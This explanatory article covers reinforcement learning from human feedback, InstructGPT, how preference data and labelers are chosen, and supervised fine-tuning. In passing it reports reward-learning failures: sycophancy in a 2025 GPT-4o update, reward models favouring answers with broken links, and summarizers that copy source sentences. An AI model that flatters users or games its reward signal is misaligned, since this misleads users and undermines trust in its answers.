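# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for General Instruction Following

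## Why language models are trained to follow instructions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. For a language model, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later applied it to individual language tasks such as summarizing. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to the full range of requests its customers submitted, from stories and translations to questions about code, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes that project in unusual detail. OpenAI used nearly the same method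 to train ChatGPT, which it released at the end of that year.

### Predicting text and doing what a user asks

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text with it, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

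That procedure does not involve users. When someone enters a request, known as a prompt, the base model treats it as the opening of a document and produces a likely continuation. A question is likely to be followed by an answer or by another question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that might continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then about Italy.

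In a longer example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. None included a frog. This is a plausible continuation of the text, since a page with one writing exercise may well have others. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine.

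The researchers did not pick among the outputs, but they chose that prompt to make their point and put no helpful text before the request. The example therefore illustrates a kind of failure but does not measure how common it was. A companion example gives a rough idea of the frequency. When asked what a list does in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it did answer about half the time across attempts. So GPT-3 could often do the task but did not reliably do it when asked. Users worked around this by writing their requests as unfinished documents. Someone who wanted baby names might type a heading, two names in a numbered list and then the numeral 3.

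Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing a user's task safely and effectively (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues call next-word prediction a *misaligned* objective for the same reason, and add that making a model bigger does not in itself make it follow a user's intent better.

Base models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but many still extend an instruction instead of carrying it out. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small Ministral 3 base model doing this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three question-and-answer pairs before each test question in its experiments, because base models do not reliably follow instructions without such examples.

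Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models are an exception. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), they answered every test question, rightly or wrongly, when given no template, while Llama and DeepSeek base models did better when a template framed the text as a conversation with an assistant. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) hypothesizes that Qwen2.5's pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs written by earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models. If so, Qwen2.5 still fits the general account, because it is continuing documents like the ones it was trained on, some of which contained such pairs.

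### The method in three steps

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Policy and reward are terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert explains them with a thermostat. Its policy is the rule for turning the heater on or off at each temperature, and its reward is a number, say 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and a complete answer corresponds to switching the heater on or off. The policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to answers. The reward is harder to define, because no sensor can measure whether a story about a frog is good.

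The procedure starts with demonstrations. Labelers, whom a developer pays to write or judge answers, receive prompts and write the answers they think the model should give. The developer then fine-tunes the base model to reproduce these answers, using the same next-token training as before. After this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model usually answers requests instead of extending them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three weaknesses of this imitation. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing poor demonstrations. Finally, the model is trained only to continue human text but must continue its own text in use, so small errors can build up.

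Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single numerical score for a prompt and answer together. Training adjusts the reward model to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. The finished reward model can score hundreds of thousands of new answers, far more than a team of labelers could feasibly judge.

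In the reinforcement learning step, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model only predicts human judgment, and its predictions are least accurate on text unlike its training data, so the developer subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

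OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, suggested that training GPT-3 to follow instructions "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI argued that this training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view of light fine-tuning, but doubts that it fits the newest models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning.

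### From simulated robots to open-ended requests

Researchers were training systems with rewards learned from human comparisons before the method was applied to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sought a way to train systems on goals that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write as a formula. One such goal was a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while the robot practiced to get higher scores from the model. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move.

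On standard simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. Results in Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

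Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for one task at a time. In two tasks, the model had to continue a passage in a set style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. For these tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make people prefer the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time.

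Training models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts took 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred their summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the text. The labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. The method worked as designed, but the labelers' judgments did not quite capture what the researchers wanted.

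Stiennon and colleagues also worked on summaries but managed their labelers differently. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement, until labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People then preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from demonstrations. Part of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about 5%.

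Ouyang and colleagues applied this method, with few changes, to the various tasks customers had requested instead of a single task. The result was as striking as the one for summaries. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### What changes when the prompt can be anything

A team training a model for one task can define a good output. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that conveyed a post faithfully to a reader who would see nothing else. A model that follows general instructions has to produce poems, summaries and code, and no definition that specific covers all of them.

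No automatic measure captures how well a model follows general instructions. Summarization researchers had ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, but it was only a rough guide. People preferred summaries from models trained against the reward model to summaries tuned for ROUGE. Public test sets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of InstructGPT's customer prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Human preference therefore became the main measure of quality as well as the training signal, which leaves no independent check on whether the labelers were judging the right thing.

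Labelers also had to work out what each request meant. A user who wants a story about a wise frog may ask for one, paste in two such stories as examples, or type only "There once was a wise frog named Julius". OpenAI asked labelers to infer the intention in each case and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. In the final evaluations, it also told them to value answering the question that users meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". Some prompts were too vague to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues give "start with where" as an example, and labelers marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of test prompts. Labelers could also be confident in a wrong reading, since they could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer, and the data do not show where they misread a request.

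One reward model learns from all these judgments and gives each answer a single score. Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so they never have to rank a poem against a summary. But the model still has to learn what makes one poem, summary or explanation of code better than another, in some cases from very few examples. Summarization, which had its own large dataset in 2020, accounted for about 4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

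### Helpful, honest, harmless

Labelers need a general definition of quality when they cannot rely on a separate one for each task. OpenAI took its wording from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that counts an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests, such as by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, states its confidence accurately (it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence) and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory text, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb,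 and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because they are easy to remember, and they concede that the criteria are ambiguous, partly subjective and bound to conflict. Ouyang and colleagues ran into each of these problems with InstructGPT. They replaced honesty with truthfulness because they could not compare a model's statements with its beliefs. They also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that depends on how the answer is used. Toxic text, for example, is harmful in a customer chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity filter. When the criteria conflicted, labelers put helpfulness first in producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the researchers graded InstructGPT by a somewhat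 different standard from the one it had learned.

Ouyang and colleagues also distinguish explicit intentions, which users state in their instructions, from implicit ones, such as the expectation that an answer will be true and free of bias or abuse. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to Axios of intentions "stated and unstated". The idea of implicit intentions applies well to truthfulness, because people who ask for a summary seldom specify that it should contain no invented facts but would object to them. It applies less well to preventing harm, because a user who asks for a bigoted joke does not implicitly want a kind one, and the interests at stake are other people's. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Here the user's explicit intent conflicts with other people's interests, and training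 a model to follow instructions does not settle which should prevail.

According to Lambert, developers now use this kind of preference training as one stage among several, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

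## Prompts, labelers and preference data

What a model learns from human feedback depends on the prompts used in training and the people who judge its answers. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of how they collected prompts and judgments, and they used quite different methods.

### Building a broad set of prompts

OpenAI wanted to train InstructGPT on real requests, but its customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, because GPT-3 did not reliably follow them. OpenAI therefore asked its labelers to make up the first prompts.

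Labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the tasks varied. Few-shot prompts combined an instruction, such as "give the sentiment of this tweet", with several example queries and answers. User-based prompts followed the uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which customers send text to its models. One labeler first rewrote the applications as vague task descriptions to protect the applicants' anonymity.

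Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned an early model on labelers' answers to these prompts, and OpenAI released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, and most of the later prompts came from their use of that page. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. The researchers excluded prompts from customers' finished products, partly because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground. The collection therefore reflects people trying out a model more than people using finished products.

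The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user, so that a user with one repetitive task could not dominate the dataset. They filtered personal information out of the training prompts. They also put all of a user's prompts into the same training, validation or test set, because a model might otherwise do well on the test by having learned particular users' habits.

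There were about 13,000 training prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Only the first two sets needed work from labelers.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote almost nine-tenths of the prompts in the SFT set. The set is less varied than its size suggests because the researchers turned each few-shot instruction into several training prompts, each asking about one example and showing the model a selection of the others. The reward-model set contains far more comparisons than prompts because labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 comparisons.

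Labelers also sorted the customer prompts in the reward-model data by use. Open-ended generation, such as stories, advertisements and emails, accounted for 45.6%. Open question answering, where the model relies on what it learned in training, made up 12.4%, and brainstorming 11.2%. Chat (8.4%) and rewriting (6.6%) came next, while classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text each made up less than 4%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

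### How OpenAI chose and instructed its labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Some customer prompts dealt with sexual, violent or political subjects, so the researchers wanted people who could recognize sensitive text and respond to it well. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers to customer prompts and wrote their own answers to prompts that called for tact. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. They graded the written answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.

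Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria. The researchers did not apply any of the cutoffs strictly and used their judgment to make the final selection. Still, the test favored people who judged text much as the researchers did.

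The hired labelers went through training, received written instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a labeler first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked the responses from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped those ties when training the reward model.

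Labelers who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two answers. Researchers on the earlier summarization project agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%, although they were judging a single, well-defined task. The screening test may not explain much of the labelers' agreement, since a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

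People are not always consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. The study was small and had a narrower focus, how models should use what they remember about a user. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers arose because the answers were close in quality, not because the labelers had different values.

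The InstructGPT data cannot separate the two. To save money, OpenAI collected only one judgment for most comparisons, so the data rarely show whether another labeler would have chosen differently.

### Anthropic's open-ended conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser design, in which crowdworkers asked one of Anthropic's models for help with any task that could be done in text. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation with it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the answer they picked. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

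In this design, the person who judges an answer also wrote the request and knows what it meant, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess what a stranger meant. But the requests came from crowdworkers inventing things to ask rather than from customers who needed help. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, also warns that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them.

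Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them use their own intuition about what was helpful. It hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that researchers had checked closely. It began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers then looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select workers for agreeing with the researchers' judgments. They later hired people on Upwork after similarly light vetting.

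Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons that both judged. This figure comes from a small sample of about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected was unrepresentative. It is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among labelers, although Bai and colleagues call it poor next to OpenAI's results. The largest reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because individual errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

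Errors that many workers share do not cancel out. The researchers had not expected workers to check facts thoroughly, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score answers with links higher, whether or not the links work.

Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three batches, each with better models than the last. The first 44,000 came from a model with only light training to act as an assistant. For the next 52,000, the model usually wrote 16 candidate answers, and an early reward model picked the best ones to show labelers. The last 22,000 came from models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly. Good answers were rare in the first batch, so the later batches gave the reward model more comparisons between good and better answers to learn from.

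Anthropic also gathered 44,000 comparisons for harmlessness. In conversations with the model, workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer from each pair. OpenAI had no separate dataset of this kind for InstructGPT.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues name four influences on what InstructGPT learned, which is more specific than the "human preferences" or "human values" that RLHF research often refers to.

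- **The labelers** wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.
- **The researchers** wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no one could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what an answer can claim to know.
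- **OpenAI's customers** supplied most of the prompts, and their interests may differ from those of the people who use their products. A company might want a chatbot that keeps users talking for as long as possible, for example.
- **People outside that customer base** had little influence. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward their contacts.

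The researchers do not claim that the labelers were the right people to ask, and they consider it impossible to train one model that suits everyone. They suggest two approaches that InstructGPT did not use: giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group, or building models that can adopt different groups' preferences.

To study how far people's preferences differ, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models. Participants began each conversation with a prompt of their choice, then rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not define a good answer, and they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

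The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. One model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Differences remained even when people had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. Models chosen by groups of 100 American men tended to suit the US sample as a whole less well than models chosen by representative groups of the same size. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the whole sample but worse for people who were not white. No model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample won about 45% of the time against three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

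These results probably overstate disagreement about everyday requests. The researchers asked participants to hold most of their conversations about their values or controversial subjects, and limited answers to about 50 words. People who disagree about abortion may still agree on which of two recipes is clearer. But all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the study left out many people whose preferences might differ most.

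Disagreement also does not always follow demographic lines. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of a large set of everyday scenarios. People of different nationalities, ages and genders favored actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets of human judgments and suggests that individual taste matters more than group membership in some of them. A developer who recruits a demographically balanced team may therefore still miss much of the variation.

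Who gives the feedback can affect the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on feedback from different social groups, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. The models' behavior depended on who had given the ratings and on technical choices. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), those choices included the rating scale and how researchers handled disagreement.

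People can express a preference only between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that language models' usual answers to a prompt are so alike that comparing them reveals little about what different people want. It therefore introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between deliberately varied answers. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

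### HelpSteer3 and the cost of human judgments

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 40,476 comparisons made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

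The dataset differs from InstructGPT's in who judged the answers. Many crowdworkers cannot tell which of two long programs is better, so NVIDIA required software engineering experience for the coding tasks (22% of the data) and a relevant degree for the science and mathematics tasks (12%). Fluent speakers judged another 20% in 13 languages other than English, and the remaining 46% covers general requests. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and the answers came from 17 models.

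Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The researchers then kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. The remaining judgments score 0.89 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to careful recruitment and quality control, but also to the filtering, so the high score is not evidence that people now agree more than InstructGPT's labelers did.

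The filtering also affects whose preferences the data contain. The researchers reasoned that wide disagreement meant a task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Removing such cases gives a reward model cleaner examples, but it also removes many of the requests on which people from 77 countries might have differed most. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing every person's judgment, so that others can train reward models that predict a range of opinions instead of one score. NVIDIA had already added individual judgments to the previous version, HelpSteer2, in an update.

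HelpSteer3 also shows how much labeling companies and instructions can matter. Scale AI's workers, who judged the general, science and coding tasks, tended to express clear preferences. Translated's workers judged the multilingual tasks and more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. For code, NVIDIA told people to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgments did poorly on coding tests that measure only correctness.

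Few organizations can afford to collect such data regularly. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a labeling company costs about $500,000. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer often has to discard much of the early data while the two sides refine the instructions. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the results, which helps explain why so little is public.

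Preference data bought for one model is also somewhat less useful for the next. Preference training works best on comparisons of answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write and what mistakes they make. The public datasets are only a partial substitute, since their answers come from other models.

### Judgments from AI models and signals from users

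Many teams therefore use an existing reward model or a language model to compare responses instead of collecting human comparisons. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human labelers. This is faster and cheaper, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's judgments were better than those in the first public datasets, which came from volunteers and loosely supervised crowdworkers.

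They also list drawbacks. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it, and OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of its output. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, GPT-4 chose the better answer in 86% of cases, while the best reward models scored above 95%. That comparison deserves little weight, because the same researchers consider RewardBench flawed and outdated, and GPT-4 is now an old model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models available, which is better evidence that human judgment remains valuable. Lambert says the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public.

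Using an AI judge still leaves open whose preferences count, because someone has to choose the judge and tell it what to look for. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles that a model uses to judge answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a version in which members of the public helped decide the principles. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as mathematics.

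Developers can also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Unlike OpenAI's labelers and Anthropic's crowdworkers, these users have a real purpose for the answers they judge. But they may approve of an answer because it flatters them, a problem that became public in 2025 with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

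Most users never press such buttons, but their behavior can also show what they liked. Someone who copies an answer into a document probably found it useful. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why this evidence is hard to use. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it, since people can read a good answer and move on. Copying also depends on the type of request. People often copy facts they have looked up but rarely copy part of a casual chat, even one they enjoyed. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would therefore undervalue good conversation.

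The researchers describe a copy as the product of two hidden factors:

*copy = liked × acted*

Whether the user liked an answer and whether they were inclined to act on it are each either 0 or 1, and the user copies the answer only when both are 1. ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate the probability that users like an answer and another to estimate the probability that they act. It uses both to calculate how likely it is that the user liked an answer without copying it. An uncopied answer then counts partly as a good example and partly as a bad one, in proportion to those probabilities.

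The researchers prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because copying data alone may not show how many users like an answer and how often those users copy it. A 20% copy rate could mean that nearly all users like the answer but few bother to copy it, or that few like it and nearly all of those copy it. ImplicitRM learned accurate reward models in experiments, but the researchers created the copying data by taking datasets of explicit ratings and simulating which users would act. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work on real users' behavior.

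## Supervised fine-tuning on instructions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations comes before any training on comparisons. Researchers still disagree about how much SFT teaches a model and how many examples it needs.

### The loss on a short example

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. In SFT it is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

*loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)*

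Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the demonstration, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the demonstration has three tokens: "Paris", a period, and a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
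|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Period | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| End marker | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 4.6 | | 0.4 |

The end marker contributes most to the loss at first, because a base model assigns a low probability to the document ending there. Training therefore has the strongest effect on that token, and the model learns to stop. In a small exercise from Lambert, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

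The model reads the prompt's tokens, but developers "mask" them, leaving them out of the sum so that training ignores how well the model predicts them. In a longer conversation, developers mask all the user's messages and train on either every assistant reply or only the last. The loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining, but developers use a lower learning rate, so each step changes the model less. The peak learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model, was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

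### Research datasets and real requests

A model meant to handle any request needs varied training examples. Public datasets that researchers already used for testing were an easy source of variety. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. For example, a pair of sentences from a translation dataset became a request to translate "The dog runs" into French, with the French sentence as the answer. Some templates reversed the task, so a dataset for classifying movie reviews also produced requests to write a review. The researchers fine-tuned a model on these examples and called it FLAN.

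The researchers grouped the datasets into twelve types of task and withheld whole types from training. For example, they tested FLAN on translation after fine-tuning it without any translation examples. FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, still beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt. Results on the withheld types generally improved as the researchers added more types to the training data. Models fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did substantially worse, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain.

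FLAN improved much less on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little. It beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets. For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, fine-tuning worsened results on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar project, whose model, T0, often outperformed models many times its size. The experiments also showed that wording the tasks in many different ways helped.

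OpenAI also drew breadth from demonstrations its labelers had written, both for customers' prompts and for their own. To compare these demonstrations with the FLAN and T0 datasets, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0. They cut T0 from 96 million examples to about a million to bring it closer to FLAN's 1.2 million. From the training runs on each dataset, they kept the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that got the highest score from their reward model.

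On customers' prompts, both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They did worse than OpenAI's SFT model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

Those two figures combine the effect of the data with that of reinforcement learning, which only InstructGPT had received. Against the SFT model, which is a fairer comparison, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. That gap is large given that the SFT model was trained on about one-seventieth as many examples, though Ouyang and colleagues call the result "slightly worse". The SFT model did have an advantage, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, although from different customers.

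Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations: public datasets contain too little of the open-ended writing and brainstorming that customers mostly wanted, and it is hard to make public datasets as varied as real users' requests. The count of customers' requests supports the first explanation, but the experiment does not separate the two. The researchers still expected the broadest instruction-following model to train on both kinds of data, as many later models have.

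### Why a lower loss can mean worse answers

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The models began to overfit after the first epoch, as their loss on demonstrations held back from training rose. Developers would normally stop there, but further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings, so the researchers chose their final SFT models by reward-model score instead of loss.

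A likely reason is that the validation loss measures the probability the model assigns to one person's wording, while labelers judge the model's own answer. Suppose further training makes the model in the earlier example more certain that an answer should begin with "Paris", so the probability of beginning with "It" drops from 0.1 to 0.01. A held-out demonstration that reads "It's Paris" then adds 2.3 more to the loss than before, although the model still answers the question correctly.

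The 16-epoch models served as the baseline in OpenAI's comparisons, but reinforcement learning started from separate models. The researchers trained these for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in and, unlike with the baseline models, used the loss to choose among them.

Later projects also found the loss to be an unreliable guide to answer quality. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw no correlation between a model's loss on held-out text and the quality of its answers. They picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), training loss fell from 0.84 to 0.34 over three epochs, but scores on tests of mathematics, science and instruction following leveled off within the first. The team continued with a checkpoint from the second epoch. Dataset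 size may explain why repeating the data helped OpenAI but not Amazon, since one epoch of Amazon's data contained about 9 million examples.

### A thousand examples or nine million

*LIMA* made the best-known case for small datasets. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

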